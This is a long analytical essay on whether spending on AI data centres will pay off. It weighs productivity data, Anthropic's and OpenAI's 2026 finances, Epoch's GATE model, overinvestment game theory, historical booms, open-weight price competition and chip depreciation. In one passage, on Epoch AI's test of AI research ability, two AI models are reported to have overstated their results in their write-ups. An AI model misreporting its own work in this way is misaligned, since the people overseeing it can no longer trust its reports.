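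US productivity has grown faster since late 2022, and economists disagree about whether AI is the cause. Cakir Melek and Miller (*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, 2026) found that a few industries account for most of the improvement and that AI adoption explains little of it. Carollo and colleagues think the causes mostly predate generative AI. But Imas (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*) sees signs of AI in data that statisticians revised upwards in early 2026. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson believes that a productivity "liftoff" has begun (Ma, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, 2026). He expects a J-curve, in which productivity dips while firms reorganise around a new technology and rises later.

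Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, has tried to separate the building boom from any gains in productivity. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody uses it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) put the extra investment into the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026 that investment had reached 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment came from abroad. Adding the effect of higher share prices, which make people spend more, brought the total to 0.6%.

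Neither figure includes any benefit from *using* AI. Furman sees signs of such a benefit but calls them "debatable and not large". In July he had suggested that AI might have added about 0.5 percentage points in total to labour productivity since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that he could find no such effect in the data.

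If Furman is right, Acemoglu's forecast was too low. The measure in Acemoglu's model closest to labour productivity is GDP, which rises 0.9% by 2034, and the economy would already have more than half of that gain. But a 0.5% gain is worth only about $170 billion a year to the United States, a fifth of the roughly $840 billion that Furman estimates the country is spending each year on data centres and their equipment.

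### The separate doubt that progress would stall

Other sceptics argued that each increase in compute was improving the models less, so the systems that would justify the spending might never arrive. This view became much more popular after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

People had waited more than two years for GPT-5 and expected as big a leap as GPT-4 had been. Many found it colder than the model it replaced, and on the first day a fault often sent questions to a weaker version. OpenAI soon brought the old model back for paying users. In *The New Yorker*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI did not get much better than this. AI shares fell later that month after the NANDA report and a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a bubble, although according to Fortune (2025) traders had misread both.

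GPT-5's reception was a poor measure of progress in the technology. OpenAI had released several better models since GPT-4, so GPT-5 looked like a small improvement on the latest one. In METR's tests at the time, GPT-5 did better than every earlier model and was roughly on the existing trend.

Progress continued, so investors who concluded in August 2025 that it was ending were wrong. METR rates programming tasks by how long they take a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Dubach reports that this length rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. By mid-2026, Carollo and colleagues described models as improving steadily and, by some measures, at an accelerating rate.

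None of this refutes the argument about slow diffusion. In early 2026, when models were becoming able to complete programming tasks that take a person a day, The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* found that AI was having little effect on output. Better models should shorten the application stage, because companies can build more reliable products with them, but hospitals will still have to approve new procedures and law firms will still have to renegotiate their fees.

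The two move together most easily in software, where the users are often the people building the tools. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. However, the time estimates came from AI models, and few workplaces resemble this one.

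Furman told Yicai that perhaps one firm in ten had worked out how to get large gains from AI. He said most had hardly begun, and some had become less productive because they had hired people to experiment with it. He was still fairly optimistic, because firms were using only a small part of what existing models could do, and output could keep rising for years even if the models never improved.

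## The case that the spending will pay

Optimists point first to AI companies' revenue, which is large despite slow gains in the wider economy. They add that the world's wage bill is far larger than the cost of data centres, and that a company may be right to spend heavily even if it will probably waste some of the money.

### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public, gave investors their first detailed look at its finances. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. In all of 2024 it was $386 million, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

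Anthropic lost $693 million on its operations in those six months, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier. It also reported an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, or 10% of revenue, which excludes employees' pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The adjusted figure makes the company look better than it should, because paying employees in shares reduces the other shareholders' stake.

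Anthropic did much better in the second quarter than in the first, taking in $11.6 billion and spending $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Revenue grew by 1,368% in a year and compute costs by 300%, so growth did not simply add to losses, as it would have if models cost as much to run as customers paid for them. Compute spending fell from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48%. The other 52% is not a gross margin, though, because the compute bill covers more than answering customers' requests, as the research firm Sacra points out.

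Operations also brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the half-year. Capital spending took only $482 million of that, because Anthropic rents most of its compute. The companies that own the data centres still have to recover their spending through that rent.

Yet Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose a lender puts $10 million into a note that converts into 1% of a company worth $1 billion. If the company's value rises to $5 billion, the lender can claim shares worth $50 million. The company then records a $40 million loss because it owes that much more, even though it has paid no cash.

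Anthropic's value rose so fast that charges of this kind came to $72.4 billion. Another $7.7 billion of the loss came from outside its operations. If the company's value had fallen, the same rules would have produced a gain. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, regards the notes as effectively converted already. Once a note becomes shares, the debt disappears and the cost falls on the older shareholders, who own less of the company.

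Press accounts of the prospectus contain some errors. Nolan's figure of roughly 13.5 times for growth in first-half revenue is based on rounded numbers. Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, but the two amounts Rijo lists total $131.7 billion. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, so by Rijo's figures it had used up less than $10 billion of its investors' money by the end of June. That is very little for a business of this size, but it was possible only because other companies had paid for the data centres.

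Anthropic reported its third-quarter results on 2 November. Revenue rose to $16.96 billion, but quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). An operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the loss to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice and at high prices, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

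Optimists can reasonably read the expensive compute as a sign of demand, since a company with idle servers would not rent more at a premium. Anthropic's existing customers also pay about nine times what they did a year ago, on average (a net revenue retention of about 900%). Firms rarely increase their spending that much on a tool that does nothing for them, even if they cannot yet find the benefit in their accounts.

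### What Anthropic's growth says about the industry

One company's success does not show that the industry's spending will pay off. OpenAI has more users but is still losing money. Its revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

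OpenAI therefore lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. But the adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage. Including that pay raises the loss to $1.35 per dollar.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Business customers provide more than half of its revenue, so the average user outside those businesses brings in less than about $1.40 a month. OpenAI is trying to earn more from these users through advertising. Optimists see them as a huge audience that the company has barely begun to charge, but most of them might leave if they had to pay.

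The two companies' results together are a better guide to the industry than either company's alone. OpenAI's first-quarter revenue in this table is calculated from its reported growth of 18% in the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion |
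| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion |

Both companies grew in both quarters, so Anthropic was not simply taking customers from OpenAI. But together they lost $8.4 billion on $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter, even with Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion.

By Cahn's method, customers would have to pay about $630 billion for AI in 2027 to justify the equipment bought since 2023. How much of that the two companies could bring in depends on how fast they keep growing:

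| Combined growth per quarter | Combined revenue in 2027 | Share of the $630 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 48%, as in the third quarter | $460 billion | 74% |
| 25% | $240 billion | 39% |
| 10% | $150 billion | 24% |

If OpenAI keeps growing at its third-quarter pace, Google, Microsoft and the other sellers could plausibly supply the rest. If it grows 25% a quarter, they would have to supply almost $390 billion, which looks very hard. OpenAI is now closer to the slower rate. Its run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September and no higher two months later. If it stays there through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter.

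Anthropic's growth may slow further. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. OpenAI has also been cutting prices aggressively. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thought demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, might be close to saturation. If so, Anthropic could struggle to pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars of compute it has already ordered. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

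The revenue is also less secure than you would expect from its growth rate. Five customers account for about a quarter of it. Between 5% and 7% of this year's revenue came from customers Anthropic later found to be breaking its usage rules, and the company presumably does not want to keep them.

Even a customer as successful as Anthropic covers only part of what the builders have to recover. Its second-quarter compute bill comes to $22 billion at an annual rate. The four largest hyperscalers are spending roughly $550 billion on AI in 2026, which will cost them about $110 billion a year in depreciation if the equipment lasts five years. It would take five customers of Anthropic's size to cover the depreciation on that one year's purchases, and the hyperscalers would need more revenue to pay for electricity and make a profit.

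Anthropic's results weaken the claim that nobody can sell frontier AI for more than it costs to provide, but they provide much less evidence about whether enough companies will be doing so by 2028.

### The arithmetic of world wages

The industry's revenue could still grow enormously if AI took over work that employers now pay people to do. JPMorgan's figures imply world economic output of about $112 trillion a year. The International Labour Organization puts labour's share of world income at a little over half, so the world's workers earn about $58 trillion a year, including the estimated labour income of the self-employed.

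Suppose AI companies can charge half of what the same work costs now:

| Share of paid work that AI does | What people earn for it now | AI revenue at half that price |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.6 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| 2% | $1.2 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 5% | $2.9 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 10% | $5.8 trillion | $2.9 trillion |

On these assumptions, AI would bring in the $630 billion that Cahn's method requires in 2027 by doing a little over 2% of the world's paid work. At the third quarter's rate, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue equals about 0.2% of world wages. AI might also do work that nobody pays for today because hiring a person costs too much. For example, a corner shop that cannot afford an accountant might pay $30 a month for AI to do its accounts.

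This is probably the main reason well-informed people can think the spending is too low. But the arithmetic depends on AI replacing labour rather than making it somewhat cheaper. If AI did all the work in the 4.6% of tasks that Acemoglu expected firms to automate, it would replace about $2.7 trillion of labour. At the 27% saving he assumed, the gain would be only about $0.7 trillion, and AI companies could not charge more than that.

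The assumed price may also be far too high. If rival AI companies undercut each other until the work cost a twentieth of the human wage, doing 5% of the world's paid work would bring them only about $150 billion a year. Employers and their customers would gain hugely, but the owners of the data centres might still lose money.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

The wage arithmetic gives no dates and does not say how much a society should spend to get there sooner. Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to work that out in 2025 with GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. GATE is a simulation of the world economy in which AI investment, automation and growth all affect each other. An imaginary planner decides how to use the world's output so that people's consumption over time is worth as much as possible to them. It works roughly as follows:

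1. The planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, computing hardware, and research into better chips and software.
2. The amount of hardware and the efficiency of the software multiply to give *effective compute*. Twice the chips and twice the efficiency give four times the effective compute.
3. The effective compute used in training determines what share of tasks AI can do. The share rises with compute until AI can do everything.
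4. The planner uses more compute to run AI on the tasks it can do, and people move to the others.
5. Output rises, which leaves more to invest in the next round.

GATE treats tasks as complements, so the tasks AI cannot do limit how much automating the others raises output. A restaurant that adds a hundred robot cooks but still has one waiter will not serve many more dinners. The modeled gains are therefore modest at first and become very large as AI takes over the last tasks.

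Users can change the assumptions. With the default settings, the planner would have invested roughly $25 trillion in AI in 2025. That is more than a fifth of world output and over 30 times what the four largest hyperscalers now plan to spend in 2026.

The result comes almost entirely from how much full automation would be worth. If it doubled the world's output, reaching it one year earlier would be worth about $112 trillion, so a planner who could buy that year for $25 trillion should do so. The result holds under fairly large changes to the other assumptions.

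GATE is still poor evidence that today's *investors* will be repaid. Its planner counts gains to everyone, not just the part that investors capture. GATE's conclusion that the world spends too little on AI may therefore be right even if investors lose money. Economists have long made this argument about basic science, which is why governments fund so much of it.

Another objection to GATE is that it makes AI's capabilities depend only on compute. AI companies may also lack suitable training data, robots may lag behind software, and AI may spread through the economy as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. GATE does make very rapid increases in investment more costly, but nobody could have bought $25 trillion of chips in 2025, because the factories to make them did not exist.

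On the default settings, the planner also knows in advance how much compute full automation takes. Real investors do not know this, and if the requirement might be a thousand times higher than they think, it makes sense for them to spend in stages and check the results of each stage before spending more. This is closer to what companies have done.

### Why a company may overspend on purpose

Companies have to order data centres about two years before they know how much demand there will be. Suppose one is deciding whether to build extra capacity. If it builds and demand turns out low, it wastes $60 billion. If it does not build and demand turns out high, it loses customers worth $300 billion. With p as the chance of high demand, building is the better choice when

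p × 300 > (1 − p) × 60

That is true whenever p is above one in six, so the company should build even if it thinks there is an 80% chance of wasting the money. This is what Pichai meant when he called underinvesting the greater risk, and it explains why an executive can expect some overcapacity without thinking the spending is foolish.

Overspending is riskier for a company that has no older business to fall back on. Amodei said that buying too much compute could bankrupt Anthropic. That risk may be one reason the company now has to rent compute at short notice.

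Trouble starts when every company reasons this way. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $200 billion. Each can spend $50 billion or $120 billion. If they spend the same amount, they split the market, and if one spends more, it gets everything. The table gives the first company's profit:

| | Rival spends $50 billion | Rival spends $120 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends $50 billion | $50 billion | −$50 billion |
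| Company spends $120 billion | $80 billion | −$20 billion |

The company and its rival are each better off spending $120 billion, whatever the other does. So both spend it and lose $20 billion each, although each would have earned $50 billion if both had held back. They cannot easily agree to hold back, since competition law generally forbids rivals to limit their investment together.

A company in this example could avoid the $20 billion loss by not competing at all. The argument for overspending therefore works best for companies that would lose something by staying out. If better AI elsewhere would cost Google $60 billion of profit from search, for instance, Google would be better off losing $20 billion on data centres, even though that would still be counted as a bad investment in AI.

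The example shows that companies could understand their position perfectly and still spend more than they would ever recover. So even if the hyperscalers know their business, it doesn't follow that they expect to earn back what they spend, though optimists sometimes argue that it does.

### If AI speeds up AI research

Falling behind would do a company much more harm if AI could do AI research. Suppose two companies each improve their models by one point a month, and one is three points ahead. Once a model reaches 100 points, it doubles the speed of its owner's research. The leader gets there first and then improves by two points a month while the follower still improves by one. When the follower reaches 100 three months later, the leader is at 106. The follower is still three months behind, but the gap that customers see between the two models has doubled from three points to six.

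A company that believes this will spend almost any amount to avoid being the follower. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reported.

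Faster research would also bring AGI sooner, perhaps soon enough to pay for the equipment that companies are buying now. But it would probably make models cheaper to run, and rivals could use many of the same discoveries to cut their prices. The leading company would gain most if it kept its methods secret for longer than the equipment lasts, which few technology companies have managed.

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his timeline for superintelligence. Earlier that year, he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

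Mathematics may be a misleading guide to AI research. A computer can check a proof in seconds, so a model gets a clear answer each time it tries something. A new training method has to be tested in experiments that take time and money, and the results are often ambiguous.

Epoch AI's October 2026 test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, somewhat supports this doubt. Its researchers asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. This was a single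 task, and a model does not need to invent whole methods to save researchers time. Still, the results make it hard to believe that AI could already replace researchers.

Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, expects a longer wait than Patel does. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. He clearly still expects AI to be valuable, since spending trillions on it is justified under his own model.

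Most servers bought in 2026 will be out of date by about 2032. If Patel is right, they will still be running when AI can do the work of the best experts, and their owners could charge prices that reflect this. On Erdil's median estimate, they will be scrapped about eight years before full automation, so their owners will have to recover the cost while the servers do a much smaller share of the world's work.

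## The case that AI will succeed and many of its investors will lose

Even if Patel is right about how soon AI will match the best experts, the people who paid for today's servers could lose money. Competition might pass the gains to customers, or newer chips might make the servers obsolete before they have earned back their cost. Investors may also have bet on outcomes that cannot all happen. People who hold this view don't doubt the technology, so a better model does little to change their minds.

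### Railways and fibre

British railway shares fell by about two thirds between the summer of 1845 and the spring of 1850. Parliament had approved hundreds of new lines, many of them competing for the same traffic, and in 1847 railway building took up almost 7% of national income. By comparison, American spending on data centres is about 2.5% of GDP, at Furman's estimate of $840 billion a year. While the shares fell, Britain roughly tripled its network, from about 2,000 miles to 6,000. The line from London to York, approved in 1846, still carries express trains to Scotland.

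Telecom companies in the late 1990s laid fibre for traffic that did not exist. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, a claim that the researcher Andrew Odlyzko traced to the telecom company WorldCom. It was actually doubling about once a year, as *AI Capex Arms Race* recounts. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows nearly 2,000-fold, compared with eightfold if it doubles every year. This helps explain why 95% of the fibre lay idle in 2001.

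Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, went bankrupt in January 2002 owing about $12 billion. A Singaporean company then bought about three fifths of it for $250 million. An owner who pays that little can charge low prices and still make a profit, so much of the original investment's value went to the new owners and to internet users.

Technology shares in general did almost as badly. The Nasdaq index fell 77% and nearly 5,000 companies failed, according to The Hustle's *What happens when the AI bubble pops?* In the same article, the historian John Turner points out that the boom left behind the infrastructure of the internet. His co-author William Quinn describes a smaller case from the 1890s, when about 400 bicycle makers in Birmingham sold shares to the public and three quarters of them went bankrupt about a year later. Small investors who bought late lost the most,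 but the factories helped start the British car industry.

The comparison with AI fails in one important way, because a chip bought in 2026 will be nearly worthless by 2036, whereas fibre that lay idle in 2001 was still good in 2011. About 65% of Alphabet's technical investment goes on servers and networking equipment. So if demand arrived ten years late, perhaps a third of the money would have bought something still useful, mainly buildings and power connections. After a crash, anyone could also go on using the models that companies have already published.

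History does not show that investors in a boom lose *on average*, either. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites research which found that a steep rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily lower the average return. It also lists cloud computing as an infrastructure boom that paid off for its builders.

### Competition passes the gains to customers

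An AI company can charge far more than its costs only while no competitor offers something nearly as good. Open-weight models limit how long that lasts. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough chips can run the model, often without paying the developer.

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 93 days behind the best closed models, counting from when a publicly available closed model first reached its score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out, so the gap hasn't clearly narrowed.

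Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the gap in real work may be longer than Raschka's figure suggests.

Even so, a developer's lead over free models is very short compared with the life of a server. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and a free model catches up in three months. To recover the training cost in that time, the developer must earn $1 billion a month after running costs. If it earns less, it has to keep customers after the free model catches up for some other reason, such as reliability or the trouble of switching.

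Prices show the pressure. In July 2026 a million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $15 from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). OpenAI's mid-priced model then became much cheaper:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Price per million tokens of output |
|---|---|---|
| June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 |
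| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, temporary discount | $20 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $10 |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, for comparison | $10 |

The OpenAI prices come from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), and Kimi's from *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI also cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% in July. Woolf notes that without that cut, DeepSeek's V4 Pro would have beaten Luna on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost.

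OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had made their models cheaper to run and were passing on the savings (Forlini and Nolan 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). If costs fell as fast as prices, the companies' margins did not shrink. But a company without close rivals would have kept at least part of the savings. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense-management company Ramp, told Forlini and Nolan that the price war was reducing both companies' ability to profit from AI.

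*Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argues that open-weight models can set the price even if few people use them. If a bank can do a job for $1,000 using a free model, and a closed model does it well enough to save the bank another $300, the closed model's developer can charge at most $1,300. Patience also notes that Meta published a large open-weight model in October, from which it earns nothing directly. Companies that need to make money from their models will find it hard to compete with a company that doesn't.

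Customers are also learning to save expensive models for the hardest parts of a job. The programming company Cursor estimated that building a web browser entirely with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would cost a little over $10,000. Splitting the work between its own model and one of Anthropic's cost $1,339. Cursor has an interest in this result, but The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that business customers at a conference also said open models and price cuts were holding down their bills.

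### How long a chip lasts

Burry and other critics say the hyperscalers overstate their profits by assuming their chips will last too long. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers and takes in $25 billion a year after running costs. If it expects to use the servers for six years, it records $10 billion of depreciation and $15 billion of profit a year. If it expects to use them for three, it records $20 billion of depreciation and $5 billion of profit, though it has the same amount of cash.

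The critics' fear is that companies will assume six years and then have to scrap the servers after three. The table shows the cost recorded each year:

| Year | Lasts six years, as expected | Lasts three years, as expected | Expected to last six, scrapped after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 2 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 3 | $10 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
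| 4 to 6 | $10 billion a year | none | none |
| Total | $60 billion | $60 billion | $60 billion |

In the last column, the company reports high profits for two years and then has to write off $30 billion at once.

Hyperscalers once assumed that servers lasted three or four years and now assume five or six (Cooper 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). In the early 2025 reporting season, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened it for some of its own. Critics took this as evidence that managers pick whatever number suits them.

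Cooper disagrees, because companies use the same equipment in different ways. A company that plans to sell its servers after three years deducts the expected resale price from their cost. If that price is $18 billion in the example above, yearly depreciation is $14 billion instead of $20 billion. Mistakes also become visible eventually, as when Amazon recorded about $920 million of charges for equipment it decided to retire early.

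Chips rarely wear out in three years. Google Cloud shut down the last of its P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026). In one research cluster, fewer than 1% of the A100 and H100 chips needed replacing each year, though that rate is based on only six replacements.

But Zeoli thinks the accounts fail to reflect that a chip can work for nine years and still earn most of its money early. Suppose a $40,000 chip earns $20,000 in its first year and 30% less each year after that. Over six years it earns about $59,000, three quarters of it in the first three years. Spreading the chip's cost evenly over six years puts only half of it in those first three. Profits are therefore overstated at first and understated later, even if six years is the right estimate of the chip's life. While a company is buying more chips every year,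 most of its chips are young, so its total profits will be overstated.

The accounting dispute matters to people who value shares by reported profits, but whether the investment pays off depends on how long the chips actually earn money. For a 10% annual return on the $60 billion, the servers must bring in $13.8 billion a year after running costs if they last six years, and $24.1 billion a year if they last three.

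Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, adds that a company may need to replace working chips just to keep its customers. For example, a search engine has to upgrade or lose users if a rival uses newer chips to give better answers. Such spending can exceed depreciation for years without making the company bigger.

### Bets that cannot all succeed

In *Bubble Politics*, an essay written soon after GPT-5's release, Anton Leicht argues that much of the money in AI is in investments that can succeed only if others fail. He expects AI to change the world soon, and he worries mainly about what a crash would do to AI policy.

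His first example is the location of data centres. A few places with plenty of energy and money, such as the United Arab Emirates, might run AI for the whole world, or every country might insist on its own data centres to keep control of its data and supply. Investors are paying for both, but if one plan works, much of the capacity built for the other will have too few customers.

Leicht's other example is the competition between model developers and wrappers, the firms that build products on their models. A wrapper might sell a contract-drafting tool that sends each request to OpenAI. If general models become good enough to draft contracts without the tool, lawyers will stop paying for it. If models become interchangeable, the wrapper can use whichever is cheapest, and model developers will earn very little.

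The market isn't necessarily wrong to put a high price on both sides. Suppose exactly one of two projects will succeed, and it will be worth $100 billion. If each has an even chance, investors should pay $50 billion for each, leaving aside the return they require. Someone who owns both will get their money back. Investors lose as a group only if they are overconfident. If the backers of each project think it has an 80% chance, they will pay $160 billion in total for something worth $100 billion.

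Leicht doesn't show that investors are that overconfident, but Ryan Cummings, who works at an economic policy institute at Stanford, told The Hustle that the market was pricing every leading AI company as though it would win. The examples are also more compatible than they sound, since a government could keep its tax records in a national data centre and let its citizens use chatbots that run in Abu Dhabi.

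### Which parts of the industry look overpriced

Wang and Chen try to avoid calling the whole industry a bubble or denying that there is one. For them, a bubble is the part of a price that expected future cash cannot justify. They propose to measure it by comparing an asset's price P with its estimated fundamental value F:

residual exuberance = log P − log F

A share that costs $150 and seems to be worth $100 scores about 0.4. A high score could also mean that the estimate of F is too low, so they want analysts to combine five kinds of evidence:

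1. How much of a company's business really depends on AI.
2. What its future cash is worth under several scenarios.
3. Whether its price is growing explosively, which means that rises get larger as the price gets higher.
4. Whether publicity and share sales are growing faster than the business.
5. Whether its equipment can pay for itself, given its useful life, running costs and the cost of capital.

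The results would put each part of the industry into one of four classes. A *buildout* is heavy investment that future cash can plausibly support. A *boom* is rapid, uncertain growth with an improving underlying business. *Bubble risk* means prices are rising faster than the business and evidence of payback is weak. A *fragile bubble* also depends on continued outside financing while the economics get worse.

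Wang and Chen don't actually run the tests. Their classifications are judgements based on published evidence up to May 2026:

| Part of the industry | What supports its value | What could go wrong | Tentative class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading chip and cloud companies | Real revenue, and for chips high margins | Shortages end, or new capacity earns little | Buildout or boom |
| Speculative data-centre projects | Scarce power and capacity | Chips age faster than the loans | Bubble risk |
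| Highly valued private model developers | Fast growth | Rival models become interchangeable | Bubble risk |
| Applications with little of their own | Useful in particular jobs | Customers can switch easily | Bubble risk |

Some of this is already out of date, because Anthropic is no longer a private company with secret accounts and investors can now check its margins. The test for explosive prices also needs care, because a share price might well grow explosively without a bubble when the company's revenue has grown 14-fold in a year, as Anthropic's has.

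The bigger problem is that the parts of the industry depend on one another. Nvidia looks safe in the table because its revenue is real, but much of that revenue comes from companies building data centres for model developers. If those developers are overvalued and run short of money, Nvidia's sales will fall too. Wang and Chen recognise this risk and propose a test for it, but their classification still makes suppliers like Nvidia look safer than they may be.

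### Reasons the losses might be smaller

Even a free model needs chips to run on. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. While compute is this scarce, its owners can charge a good price for it, whichever model customers choose. Competition from open-weight models is therefore a much bigger threat to OpenAI and Anthropic than to the companies that own data centres. Such competition may even help data centre owners, because cheaper AI attracts more use.

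Older chips have held their value better than many people expected. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, once said that after its next generation of chips came out "you couldn't give Hoppers away". But the H100, a Hopper chip released in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026, up 22% in a month, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. At that price, an owner who rents one out 80% of the time takes in about $23,000 a year before costs. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 rents were still rising in late November.

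Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* gives demand for open-weight models as one reason older chips remain useful. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it benefits from interest in this market, but its argument makes sense because a company that wants cheap AI for simple work has little need for the newest chips.

These rents suggest that three years is too short a life for chips bought in 2022 and 2023, but they are weaker evidence about chips bought in 2026. The H100's rent is high partly because companies cannot get enough newer chips. It also ranged from about $2.50 to over $3 within a month. If the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment now on order arrives and demand grows more slowly, the oldest chips will probably lose customers first. Wang and Chen also warn that buyers may order more than they need during a shortage and cancel when it ends.

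Price cuts don't necessarily reduce revenue either. Data from Vercel, a company that gives developers access to many AI models, show that the average price per token fell to 43% of its April level by October. Woolf reports that total spending through the service still rose, so customers must have used at least 2.3 times as many tokens. Some of that growth may have come from new customers joining Vercel.

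Many users will also pay extra for the best model. The newsletter Interconnects argues that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro and scored 58 to Kimi's 55 on one widely used index. A programmer who earns $80 an hour will pay another $10 a day if the better model saves 15 minutes. But that programmer can switch as soon as another company's model is better, so the industry can count on the extra money more than any one company's shareholders can.

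## Whether AI that can do a job would cost less than a person

A programmer who pays extra for a better model still does part of the job. To replace the programmer, AI has to produce work that the employer accepts and cost less than the programmer's salary, and even AGI might be too expensive.

### The cost of an accepted result

AI models often fail, so the price of one attempt is a poor guide to the price of a finished job. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. Employers usually have to pay someone to check the work as well, which gives:

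cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

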